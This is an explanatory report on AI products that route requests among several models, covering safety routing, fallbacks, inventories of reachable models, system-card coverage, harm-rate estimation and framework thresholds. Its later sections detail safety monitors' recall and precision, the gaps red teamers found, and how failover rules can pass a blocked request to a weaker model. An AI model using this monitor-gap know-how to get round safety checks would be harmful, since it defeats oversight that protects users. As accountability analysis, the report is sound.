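# Accountability, logging and legal responsibility for AI products that route among several models

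## How one product comes to be answered by several models

An AI product such as ChatGPT or Claude may use several AI models to write its answers under one name. A component called a router picks a model for each request, and rules determine what happens when a model refuses, a server fails or a user exhausts a quota. Each model has its own safety documentation, and the law may place different duties on the companies behind it, so accounting for an answer starts with finding out which model wrote it.

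A complaint on OpenAI's community forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, describes a ChatGPT Plus subscriber who was paying to use GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but got an answer from a different one. When the subscriber took a picture with the app's camera, ChatGPT replied that it could not talk about the subscriber's looks. OpenAI's support staff attributed this to a test of "safety routing", which moved certain messages to GPT-5 when the system detected emotional or sensitive content. The subscriber suspected a bug. This account comes only from the subscriber.

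OpenAI has publicly confirmed that ChatGPT can switch models in mid-chat. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) on 28 September that the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 designed for such contexts when the topic was sensitive and emotional. The switch was temporary and applied to single messages. The Decoder reported that users were not notified and learned which model was active only if they asked. Users had also spotted a dedicated variant named "gpt-5-chat-safety". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, even paying users could not turn the behaviour off.

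In this conversation, the requested model (the one the user asked for) was GPT-4o, and the serving model (the one that produced the text) was GPT-5. A reachable model is any model that the router or a fallback rule could have selected. A silent substitution occurs when a model other than the requested one answers and neither the user nor the calling software learns of the change. OpenAI's practice in September 2025 came close to this, since people could find out about the change only by asking.

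### Five kinds of switching

Routing by difficulty or cost happens before any model answers. The router assesses each request and sends easy ones to a fast, cheap model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length before replying.

In a safety fallback, the first model declines a request, or a safety classifier (a program that screens requests and answers for dangerous content) blocks it, and the product passes the request to a second model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that in the Claude apps the second model is less capable and the reply bears its name. OpenAI's diversion of emotional messages also had a safety purpose, but it was routing rather than fallback because the router acted before any model had declined anything.

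Failover sends a request elsewhere when a model or its host returns an error or is overloaded. Only the machine changes if the second host runs the same model. If it runs a different one, a different system card applies and the legal duties may change too, even though the content of the request did not prompt the switch.

Some products switch users to a smaller model when a message counter reaches a limit. In mid-2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours, after which a mini version of the model answered until the limit reset. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that GPT-5.5 Instant Mini began filling this role in July 2026 and was left out of the model menu, so users could not select it. OpenAI also uses the term "fallback" for such a model, which can mislead an investigator into thinking that a model refused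 the request or a classifier blocked it, when neither happened.

Sticky routing keeps a conversation on the model it was switched to. After a safety fallback in the Claude apps, the model menu stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. OpenAI's diversion of September 2025 instead applied message by message. If the third message of a ten-message conversation triggers a switch, the second model writes eight of the ten answers under sticky routing but may write only one under per-message routing. Retiring a model can also leave answers from two models in one transcript. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

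### The GPT-5 router

GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in August 2025, brought routing to public attention. The GPT-5 system card describes "a unified system" with three parts: a fast model for most questions (gpt-5-main), a deeper reasoning model for harder problems (gpt-5-thinking), and a router that chooses between them in real time. The router bases its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit intent, so a phrase such as "think hard about this" can affect which model it picks. Once a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model handled the remaining queries. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface (API) could call the reasoning model directly.

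OpenAI continuously trained the router on when people switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often answers proved correct. The same question could therefore reach the fast model one week and the reasoning model another, so repeating a prompt months later is weak evidence of which model answered it the first time.

Companies have practical reasons to route among models. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, cites the cost of running large models and the value of keeping older ones in service. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called the earlier menu of models a "very confusing mess". But many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model and resented the loss of control. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whom Goldman interviewed, believed that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, which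 would mean that more than one model produced some answers, but he could not confirm it.

### ChatGPT's routing in late 2026

Over the following year OpenAI withdrew much of the routing by difficulty. Soon after the launch it added Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, and users could hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had answered, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*. On 11 December 2025 OpenAI ended automatic switching to a reasoning model for Free and Go users, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). The Decoder reported that by March 2026 the Auto function had moved into a settings panel. On 14 September 2026 OpenAI also retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers, but its release notes said that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety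 purposes".

OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card that it planned to merge its fast and reasoning models into one. As of late November 2026, its help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists a single named model, GPT-6 Sol, for every GPT-6 setting from Instant to Extra High, so a request that needs more thinking no longer has to go to a different model. A newer model, GPT-6.2, began to reach the paying plans on 23 November, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026).

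The table gives the position for ordinary chat in late November 2026, with the automatic changes that OpenAI still documents.

| Plan and setting | Serving model | Automatic change that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Plus and Pro, Instant | GPT-6.2 where it has arrived, otherwise GPT-6 Sol | A switch for safety purposes |
| Business, Instant | The same | Extra reasoning while Instant stays selected |
| Enterprise, Instant | The same | A higher thinking level, only in workspaces with specialised medical routing |
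| Paid plans, Medium and above (except Pro) | The same | Possibly another available model after a Thinking limit |
| Pro setting, GPT-6 Pro selected | GPT-6 Astra | On the $200 plan, GPT-5.6 Thinking after the weekly limit |
| Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna; OpenAI's pages conflict | No automatic switch to a reasoning model since December 2025 |

The Business entry comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and the Enterprise entry from its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, which adds that older models may still route requests for safety or for personal finance features. Both pages still listed GPT-6 Sol for ordinary chat after the GPT-6.2 rollout had begun. The conflict over the free plans is harder to resolve. OpenAI's help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI announced in its 7 October release notes that Free and Go users would get GPT-6 Luna. The release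 notes are probably right, since GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* also describes the October release as open to all users. Because a help page can be out of date, it is weak evidence of which model produced a particular answer.

The table will also soon be out of date. OpenAI will retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December, according to unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026). The downgrade for subscribers on the $200 plan may then have to go to another model. Safety routing has changed before too. In September 2025 the router used reasoning models for messages that showed acute distress, but on 3 October OpenAI began sending those messages to GPT-5 Instant, which it said now handled them equally well. Different models could therefore have answered two similar messages sent two weeks apart.

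Two models may contribute to a single spoken reply in ChatGPT Voice. One of OpenAI's GPT-Live models conducts the conversation, but since September 2026 ChatGPT Voice can also use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or to reason through harder questions.

### Who stands behind the answer

Up to five parties are involved in a routed answer. The model developer trained the model. The router operator runs the component that selected it. The product company offers the service under its own name. A business customer buys the service for its staff or clients, and the user asks the question.

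One company can hold several of these roles. In ChatGPT, OpenAI is the model developer, router operator and product company. A business customer may still influence the choice of model. The mid-2026 edition of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* describes a setting that let a workspace redirect the automatic router's reasoning requests from the Thinking model to the smaller Thinking mini. An employee with a difficult question could then get the smaller model because of an employer decision they might not know about.

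The roles divide differently when a company builds its own assistant on Claude through Anthropic's API. Automatic switching is off by default there, so a blocked request stops unless the company has opted in and configured the fallbacks itself. A company that does so is the product company and also takes on at least part of the router operator's role, because it chose to send blocked requests to a second model. Anthropic remains the model developer. The developer and the product company are also separate in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which offers OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, according to GeekWeek.

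### Models, systems and their documents

A model is a trained network, a set of numerical weights that turns an input into an output. The system is what the user deals with. It includes one or more models, the router, the safety classifiers, the standing instructions (called a system prompt), the tools, and settings such as how long a model may reason.

The system can change while the model's name stays the same. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two settings. It also shortened it at a third setting, Extended, by mistake, and did not restore it until 4 February. A log containing only the model's name would not record any of these changes. Distinguishing the system from the model also helps locate faults. Latent Space's *GPT-5's Router*, an article for engineers, identifies three possible sources of error in a product built like GPT-5: the router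 chose the wrong model, the fast model failed, or the reasoning model failed.

Developers publish two kinds of document about the safety of these systems. A system card, issued with a release, describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. Despite the name, a card may concentrate on some of the models in a system, as the GPT-5 card does. A safety framework is a standing policy that requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches set thresholds of dangerous capability.

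Under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, the "High" threshold for biology covers models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution. It made this decision about that one model, not the whole GPT-5 system.

The short name "GPT-6.2" does not identify a model without the product and date. GeekWeek quotes OpenAI as placing the 23 November version of GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. According to Mynavi News, OpenAI based that version on GPT-6.2 Sol and optimised it for everyday conversation.

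Anyone who has to account for a routed answer faces four questions, and the Plus subscriber's photograph raises all of them:

1. Which documents apply: the system card for GPT-4o, the one for GPT-5, or something written for a safety variant?
2. Which legal duties apply, and to which company?
3. What is in the record about the model requested, the models tried and the model that served?
4. Who answers for the harm, if the reply caused any?

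## Listing every model that can answer and finding the system card for each

Finding the documentation for the model behind an answer starts with listing every model that could have written it. The list needs a date because products change. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability in applications built on language models. They note that developers update weights, safety layers and system prompts after release, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later.

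### What the inventory records

The work starts from the product's configuration. Whoever compiles the inventory follows each path a request can take: which model answers first, and which one takes over if that model declines, returns an error or reaches a quota. Paths can be nested, for example when a company adds its own fallback rule to a router it rents from a cloud provider. Each reachable model gets an entry with five fields:

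1. The exact version. A name may be an alias that the host points at different versions over time. Microsoft (2026) reported in September that its alias gpt-chat-latest had moved to a version dated 6 August.
2. The host and region. The same model may run on its developer's servers or on a cloud company's, with different features.
3. The condition that selects it, such as a difficult prompt, a safety block, an outage or an exhausted quota.
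4. Whether the list can change without notice, and which company can change it.
5. The document that describes the model, with the date of the edition and the part that covers this model. If a search finds nothing, the entry reads "none found" and gives the date of the search.

The configuration shows which models could answer, and traffic records show which ones did. If a model appears in the traffic records but not in the inventory, the inventory is incomplete. A model with no traffic stays in the inventory because the product may switch to it if another model goes down.

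### Microsoft Foundry's model router

Microsoft Foundry is a cloud platform where companies build applications with models from many developers. Its model router is a trained model that reads each request and forwards it to one of the models in a pool. A company deploys the router under a single name, as if it were one model. Microsoft is the router operator and the deploying company is the product company, though the product company can limit which models the router uses.

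The version number of Microsoft's router no longer identifies the models in its pool. In December 2025 Microsoft listed 18 models under router version 2025-11-18 and described the set as fixed. In April 2026 it still described the set as fixed, although it had added four models and removed GPT-4o and its mini version, bringing the total to 20. By June the table held 28 models, and Microsoft had corrected the description to explain that it added models to the current version without changing the version number. Microsoft's *model-router*, the product's catalogue entry, listed 43 models in November 2026, still under version 2025-11-18. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. One of them, gpt-6.1-terra, is dated eleven months after the router version that offers it.

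Microsoft has frozen the two older router versions, so it adds no models to them, but they can still lose models. In September 2026 Microsoft announced that it had removed five retired models from the pool, including gpt-5-chat, and that earlier router versions did not preserve access to a retired model. The frozen version 2025-08-07 had listed gpt-5-chat among its eight models. A company also cannot rely on the router's change log for notice of changes. In April 2026 the log's latest entry was from November 2025, although the pool had changed since then.

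An auto-update setting moves a deployment to a new router version when one appears. Turning it off does not freeze the pool, because Microsoft also changes the current version in place. Companies on default settings received new models in August 2026 without redeploying anything, according to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026). Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer quoted by InfoQ, warned that a new model could change refusals, tool choice and failure patterns even if the response format stayed the same.

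If a company names a subset of models, new models stay out until the company adds them. Microsoft recommends using the subset as a "compliance gate" that includes only models the company's security team has approved. The subset also limits failover, which in a default deployment can send a request to any supported model. Failover needs at least two models, so if one model in a two-model subset is retired, the other has no backup. If the company leaves the selection empty, the router reverts to the default set, according to Microsoft's instructions.

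A company can also use Azure Policy, Microsoft's tool for enforcing rules on cloud resources, to restrict which developers' models its staff may deploy. The router applies those restrictions at deployment, so they cannot block a model that joins the pool later. A company on default settings therefore still has to compare the pool with its approved list.

The catalogue also lists models that are not available to every company. The router can select a Claude model only if the company has deployed that model separately in the same Foundry account. Ten of the 43 models listed in November were Claude models, so a company that had deployed none of them had at most 33 available.

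The router has three modes. In Balanced mode, the default, it picks the cheapest model whose expected quality on a prompt is within about 1% to 2% of the best. Cost mode widens that range to about 5% or 6%, and Quality mode ignores cost. The router reads the whole request, including the product company's system prompt, so editing that prompt may change which model answers. It ignores images, so it routes a photograph with a short caption based on the caption alone.

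The inventory needs each model's deployment type as well as its name to identify the host and region. A "data zone" deployment keeps requests within a geographic boundary, and the router selects only models approved inside it. Anthropic can run Claude models on Azure, which keeps prompts within Microsoft's cloud, or on its own infrastructure. Microsoft's comparison of the two options lists server-side fallback as a feature to check, so the choice of host may determine whether a second model can answer a blocked request.

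Some version fields identify a model more precisely than others. In the catalogue, most OpenAI models have a release date in this field, while many other models have only the number 1. A date can also show which model is meant when the name is wrong. Microsoft's June table listed "gpt-4.0", but the version date beside it, 20 November 2024, matches GPT-4o in other editions.

### What the GPT-5 card covers

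Once the models are listed, each must be matched to its system card, which often uses a different name for the model. The GPT-5 system card covers gpt-5-main, gpt-5-thinking and three smaller models: gpt-5-main-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano. Foundry's gpt-5-mini most likely corresponds to gpt-5-thinking-mini, because OpenAI offered developers the reasoning models. Someone who relied on the names alone could mistake it for gpt-5-main-mini and read the wrong results.

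The main text of the GPT-5 system card focuses on gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, and the evaluations of the other models are in the appendix. In August 2025, ChatGPT users who had reached a usage limit got answers from a mini model, so the evaluations relevant to those answers are in the appendix.

OpenAI describes the router in the card's introduction but names only models when it sets out the scope of its evaluations. It mentions no measurement of how often the router sends a risky prompt to the model less able to handle it. The inventory should therefore list the passage on the router as a description of a component, not as a test result. Even a test at launch would have gone out of date quickly, because OpenAI kept training the router on users' behaviour.

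*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the model family, argues that OpenAI made the meaning of "model" unclear by including routing, safety mechanisms and reasoning options in what the public regards as the model. An inventory can avoid this confusion by giving the router its own entry, with its version and any document that describes it.

### The addendum of October 2025

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (27 October 2025) compares the 15 August and 3 October versions of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update and reported that responses falling short of its desired behaviour had dropped by 65% to 80%.

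The main measure is the share of answers in which an automated grader found no content that OpenAI's policies disallow. That share rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on prompts showing signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on prompts testing unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Some results got slightly worse. The score on extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and the rate of false answers on a factual test rose from 49% to 52%.

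The August column applies to an answer from September 2025, because OpenAI had not yet released the improved version. Someone who recorded only the name "GPT-5 Instant" could wrongly assume that the model that gave the answer already had the later safety training.

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and cautioned that the error rates did not represent average traffic. It tested how GPT-5 Instant responded to sensitive messages, but not whether ChatGPT's router recognised such messages and sent them to the right model.

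### Shared and revised cards

One system card may cover several models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 covers Sol, Terra and Luna, all of which are in Foundry's pool, but it reports some findings for only two of them. The entry for Luna should therefore point to Luna's results, not just to the card.

Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in one card as two configurations of the same model. It tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly, since the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable for answers that Fable 5 writes itself. But Fable 5 is the version for general use, and its safeguards can pass a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The inference doesn't cover the answers Opus 4.8 then writes, so the right document for those is the Opus 4.8 card.

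Anthropic also revised the card after release. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI documents, the original edition described a safeguard that limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier language model development, with no fallback and no notice to the user. The revised edition describes a safeguard that falls back to an Opus model. If the summary is accurate, the two editions list different models as answering the same request, so the inventory has to record which edition was in force.

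A company that had limited Foundry's router to three models might make these entries:

| Reachable model | Version | Host | What selects it | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 2025-08-07 | Azure | Routing mode or failover | GPT-5 card, appendix, probably under gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 2026-07-09 | Azure | Routing mode or failover | GPT-5.6 card, results for Luna |
| claude-fable-5-1 | 1 | Azure or Anthropic, depending on the company's deployment | Routing mode or failover, once the company has deployed it | Fable 5.1 card; Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1 |

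For all three, the company would add the region and note that Microsoft can remove retired models from the subset but cannot add new ones. If Fable 5.1 can fall back to another model in that deployment, that model needs a row too, even though it is not in the subset.

### ChatGPT's diversion of GPT-4o conversations

The answers that ChatGPT gave when it diverted GPT-4o conversations in September 2025 are hard to match to a document. OpenAI had announced part of the change beforehand in a blog post of 2 September, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected", in a passage quoted that day by the blogger Reece (2025).

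GPT-4o users then complained at the end of the month. OpenAI's Nick Turley responded with the statement that Willison reproduced. He confirmed the safety routing but gave a much broader trigger, "sensitive and emotional topics", where the blog post had described acute distress.

The name "gpt-5-chat-safety" comes from users, not from Turley's statement. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, the pseudonymous user Lex (2025) examined 48 ChatGPT exchanges and their metadata. One field showed that an automatic switcher was on, and another gave the responding model as gpt-5-chat-safety. In one pair of prompts, "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, while a version that added praise and addressed the chatbot as "Nexus" went to the safety model. The Decoder reported another label, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", for a model that seemed to handle prompts that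 might be asking for something illegal.

Lex's data are fairly good evidence that the label existed, because Lex published them and other users reported similar results. They are weaker evidence of what triggered the switch, because they come from one person, who used a local AI model to parse them, and the two prompts in the pair differ in both praise and form of address. Lex's conversations also began on GPT-5's Auto setting, not on GPT-4o, so the evidence that GPT-4o chats were diverted comes from Turley's response to the complaints and from other users' reports. One of these users wrote in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025) that a small information icon in the desktop version showed that GPT-5 had answered, but that the mobile app had no such indicator.

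A label in technical data does not identify the model, since it could refer to a separately trained model or to an existing GPT-5 model with different instructions. This label matches none of the model names in the introduction to the GPT-5 card. If an answer came from the model with this label, as the reply to the Plus subscriber's photograph may have, the entry should give the label, where it was seen and "no document matched". The GPT-4o card does not apply, because GPT-4o did not write the answer. The GPT-5 card applies only if someone can show that one of the models it covers wrote the answer.

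### How far 2026 cards test a routed product

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) probably comes closest to reporting a test of a product in which several models contribute to the answer. OpenAI evaluated its GPT-Live voice models with delegation to other models switched on, to match deployment. On difficult prompts taken from users' voice conversations, GPT-Live-1 scored 97% for avoiding unsafe answers about illicit behaviour, against 74% for the earlier voice model. On emotional reliance, it scored 82%, against the earlier model's 88%, a difference OpenAI said was not statistically significant.

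These scores do not measure the product's harm rate. OpenAI chose prompts that the older voice models had handled badly, and it did not weight the results by how often such prompts occur. The tables do not separate delegated answers from the voice model's own. OpenAI's red teamers, who tried to provoke unsafe behaviour, worked with the system-level safeguards switched off. OpenAI ran the evaluation before ChatGPT Voice began using GPT-6 Astra.

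OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking estimates how often violations would occur in representative traffic. It estimates that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million. The estimate covers only this model, without OpenAI's other safety layers, and uses the distribution of conversations that GPT-5.2 Thinking received. If the router sent GPT-5.4 Thinking a different mix of prompts, the estimate would no longer hold.

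Outside evaluators faced a similar choice with Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, some ran a "pure" evaluation that tried to exclude the influence of Opus 4.8, while others ran a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. The pure evaluation suits a model's entry in the inventory, though the practical one is closer to what a user of the product experiences.

### Why model cards do not add up to a product card

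It is tempting to take the harm rate from each model's card, weight it by the model's share of traffic and add up the results. The sum is correct only if each rate describes the prompts that the router sends to that model. For a product with *n* models, the harm rate *H* is:

*H* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

Here *w* is the share of the product's answers that come from a given model, and *h* is the proportion of those answers that are harmful. A system card reports the proportion of harmful answers on the developer's own test prompts, not *h*.

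A hypothetical product has two models. A fast model gives 90% of the answers and has a harm rate of 0.1% in its system card. A reasoning model gives the other 10% and has a harm rate of 0.5% in its card. Based on the cards, the estimated harm rate for the product is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.14%.

But the router sends easy prompts to the fast model, whose harmful-answer rate on them is 0.05%, and difficult ones to the reasoning model, whose rate on them is 2%. The product's overall rate is therefore 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.245%. In a million answers, 2,450 are harmful, compared with the 1,400 expected if prompts were routed at random. About 82% of the harmful answers come from the reasoning model, although it writes only a tenth of all answers.

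Both cards in this example can be accurate. Suppose the reasoning model gives harmful answers to 5% of risky prompts and to no ordinary ones. If 10% of the test prompts are risky, the harm rate on its card is 0.5%. If 40% of the prompts the router sends it are risky, its harm rate in the product is 2%. A change to the router could alter that share, and therefore the product's harm rate, even if the models and their cards stay the same.

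The formula can also give too high an estimate of harm, because many developers test on deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI did so in its addendum, where the October version of GPT-5 Instant failed 7.4% of the mental health tests. Using that figure would greatly overstate the harm in ordinary traffic. Safety classifiers further complicate the estimate. In Foundry, a company sets one content filter for the whole router, and that filter may block harmful text that a test of the model alone would have counted.

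System cards could support a better estimate if developers reported harm rates separately for each type of prompt. The router operator could then weight those rates by the mix of prompts each model receives. The estimate would still be wrong if the router sent a model the hardest prompts within each type, so it cannot replace a test of the whole product.

### Measuring the product's harm rate

The direct test is to take a random sample of the answers the product has served and grade them for harm, without telling the graders which model wrote each one. The sample has to include answers that followed a fallback or failover, and the definition of harm must be the same for every model. Each response from Foundry's API includes the selected model's name, so a company using it can also calculate a harm rate for each model. If privacy rules prevent a company from using real conversations, it can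 run representative prompts through the complete product, with the router, filters and fallback rules switched on. Some prompts need the preceding conversation too, because the router may use it.

The sample must be large to distinguish a harmful-answer rate of 0.245% from one of 0.14%. At a true rate of 0.245%, 1,000 answers would contain only two or three harmful ones on average. With 100,000 answers, the 95% margin of error is about 0.03 percentage points, which is small enough to tell the two rates apart. A company can use a smaller sample if it grades extra answers from rarely used models and then weights the results by each model's share of real traffic.

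Microsoft advises companies to compare its router with their existing model on quality, cost and latency, using at least 100 of their own prompts. A run of 100 prompts is too small to measure a harm rate of 0.245%, because it would most likely contain no harmful answers. Microsoft also advises companies to rerun a fixed set of requests when the pool of models changes. That is a good way to detect a change in behaviour, but measuring the current harm rate requires a fresh sample, because users' requests change too.

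Grader errors matter more when harm is rare. If an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, it adds about 0.1 percentage points to the measured rate, which would raise the 0.245% in this example to roughly 0.345%. People should therefore check the flagged answers, and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many harmful answers the grader missed.

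## Applying safety-framework thresholds when only some of the models cross them

Developers set capability thresholds for models, because a threshold describes what a trained network could help someone do. Users deal with a product, which may combine one model above a threshold with several below it. To find out which safeguards applied to a particular answer, the person checking has to establish, for each type of risk, which models the product can use that the developer treats as over the threshold, which requests reach them, and which safeguards run on that traffic.

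### GPT-5 in biology and chemistry

OpenAI's launch summary for GPT-5 applied the High designation to gpt-5-thinking, while a passage in the full system card applied it to "this launch". The card's list of safeguards is more precise. OpenAI wrote there that its system-level protections covered all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, including gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that uses extra computing power for parallel attempts at an answer. The list leaves out gpt-5-main, gpt-5-main-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano.

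The protections include a two-stage monitor that checks the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer. A fast classifier flags content about biology, and a reasoning model then determines whether that content falls into a dangerous category and whether the user may see it. OpenAI also trained both models to refuse to help with weapons, and it scans their conversations to find users to ban.

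A ChatGPT user who asked a biology question in August 2025 could therefore be routed to a model with this documented monitor or to one without documented coverage. The omission of gpt-5-main means the card is not evidence that the monitor covered it, though OpenAI may still have monitored it. The inventory entry for gpt-5-main should read "High safeguards not documented".

This design limits the damage that a routing mistake can do. The monitor covers everything sent to gpt-5-thinking, regardless of why the router chose that model. A dangerous question sent to gpt-5-main instead may escape the monitor, but OpenAI did not single out that model as High. The design is sound only if gpt-5-main really is below the threshold.

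A smaller model can be at least as dangerous as a larger one. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the scenarios in OpenAI's simulated network attacks, while gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one in 2 of 30 trials. With hints, the mini model was the first to solve a harder scenario that involved breaking into an online shop. OpenAI judged that neither met the High threshold for cybersecurity, but a company that treats a mini model as the safe fallback still needs to check that model's results in each risk area.

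The monitor also makes mistakes. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of dangerous items (its recall), and 64.7% of its flags were correct (its precision). OpenAI measured these rates for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and did not repeat the test for GPT-5 because the monitor used the same models.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and rerouting for cyber risk

In February 2026 OpenAI made routing one of its safeguards. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a coding model, the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. A model meets the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI could not confirm that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but treated it as High as a precaution because it was the first model to pass the company's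 thresholds on all three of its cyber tests.

According to OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber tasks. People doing legitimate security work could keep using the stronger model by verifying their identity through a programme that OpenAI announced the same day in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

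The fallback reduced the available capability but did not remove it. The GPT-5.3-Codex card reports results for both models on 11 of its simulated attack scenarios, of which GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven and GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten. An assessor should therefore record what the fallback model can do in the area concerned, as well as that it falls below the threshold.

This monitor's flags were wrong more often than the biology monitor's in OpenAI's tests. On hard examples, the reasoning stage caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged, and only 37.1% of its flags on prompts were correct. It caught 88.8% of the model responses it should have flagged, and 24.1% of its flags on responses were correct. The reasoning stage checks only what the topic classifier passes to it, so anything the classifier misses escapes both stages. OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity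 content.

OpenAI also paid outside testers to look for gaps. In 2,151 hours they found 132 cases, confirmed by expert reviewers, in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. OpenAI concluded that the monitor needed further strengthening, but that its other layers of protection made the launch acceptable. The testers worked with earlier Codex models and a monitor set to block, so their results are evidence about the monitor's detection, not about how GPT-5.2 would have answered.

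During the rollout, some checks applied to the account, and OpenAI planned to replace most of them with checks on individual requests. A flagged account could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex until its owner joined the trusted access programme, so the text of a harmless request may not show why GPT-5.2 answered it. At first, only the latest alpha version of the Codex command-line tool notified users of rerouting, and OpenAI expected to add notices to its other clients within days. Until it did, users of those clients could be rerouted without being told, although API request logs showed which model had responded.

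OpenAI's later safeguards leave more of the switching to users and developers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company extended the cyber protections to a general-purpose model. According to OpenAI's help centre, users of some GPT-5.6 models may see a message that a request needs additional safety checks, and can retry it on a faster and possibly less capable model. The response for API customers is stricter. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company may temporarily withdraw their access and return an error that cites its cyber policy.

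A product company can accidentally undo the safeguard behind that error if its failover rules treat every error as an outage. The rules would then pass the blocked request to the next model in line, perhaps one from another developer with weaker safeguards. The company should write its rules so that a policy error stops the request or sends it to a fallback model that the company has assessed for that risk.

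### Anthropic's fallbacks in autumn 2026

Anthropic documents its fallbacks in more detail. Its classifiers cover four categories: offensive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which here means attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning. The result depends on the category and the requested model. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* with its equivalent page for Opus models, as both stood in October 2026.

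| Requested model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Frontier AI development | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model, version not specified | Listed as a fallback category, no version specified |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked outright |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback; safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 | No fallback | Blocked outright |

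One conversation can involve three models under these rules. If a user asks Fable 5.1 about virology, Opus 5 may answer, and the menu then stays on Opus 5. A later request for penetration testing may fall back from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. The classifiers also read files, web results, stored memory and data from connected services, so text the user never typed can cause a switch.

Users can turn off automatic switching in the settings of the Claude apps and Claude Code. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and retry or manually send it to a less capable model. An Opus 4.8 answer may therefore follow a safety block even without an automatic fallback. Organisations in Anthropic's verification programmes for security or life sciences work may have different restrictions, so the inventory should note whether the account belongs to one.

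The host and the interface matter too. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on 6 August 2026 in its own apps and on its own platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow, so for a time the same model could have different safeguards on different hosts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 said in June that some Claude interfaces had an automatic fallback that users could not configure. The October help page describes an off switch in every product it lists. An answer from June may therefore have come from an interface where the user could not turn the fallback off.

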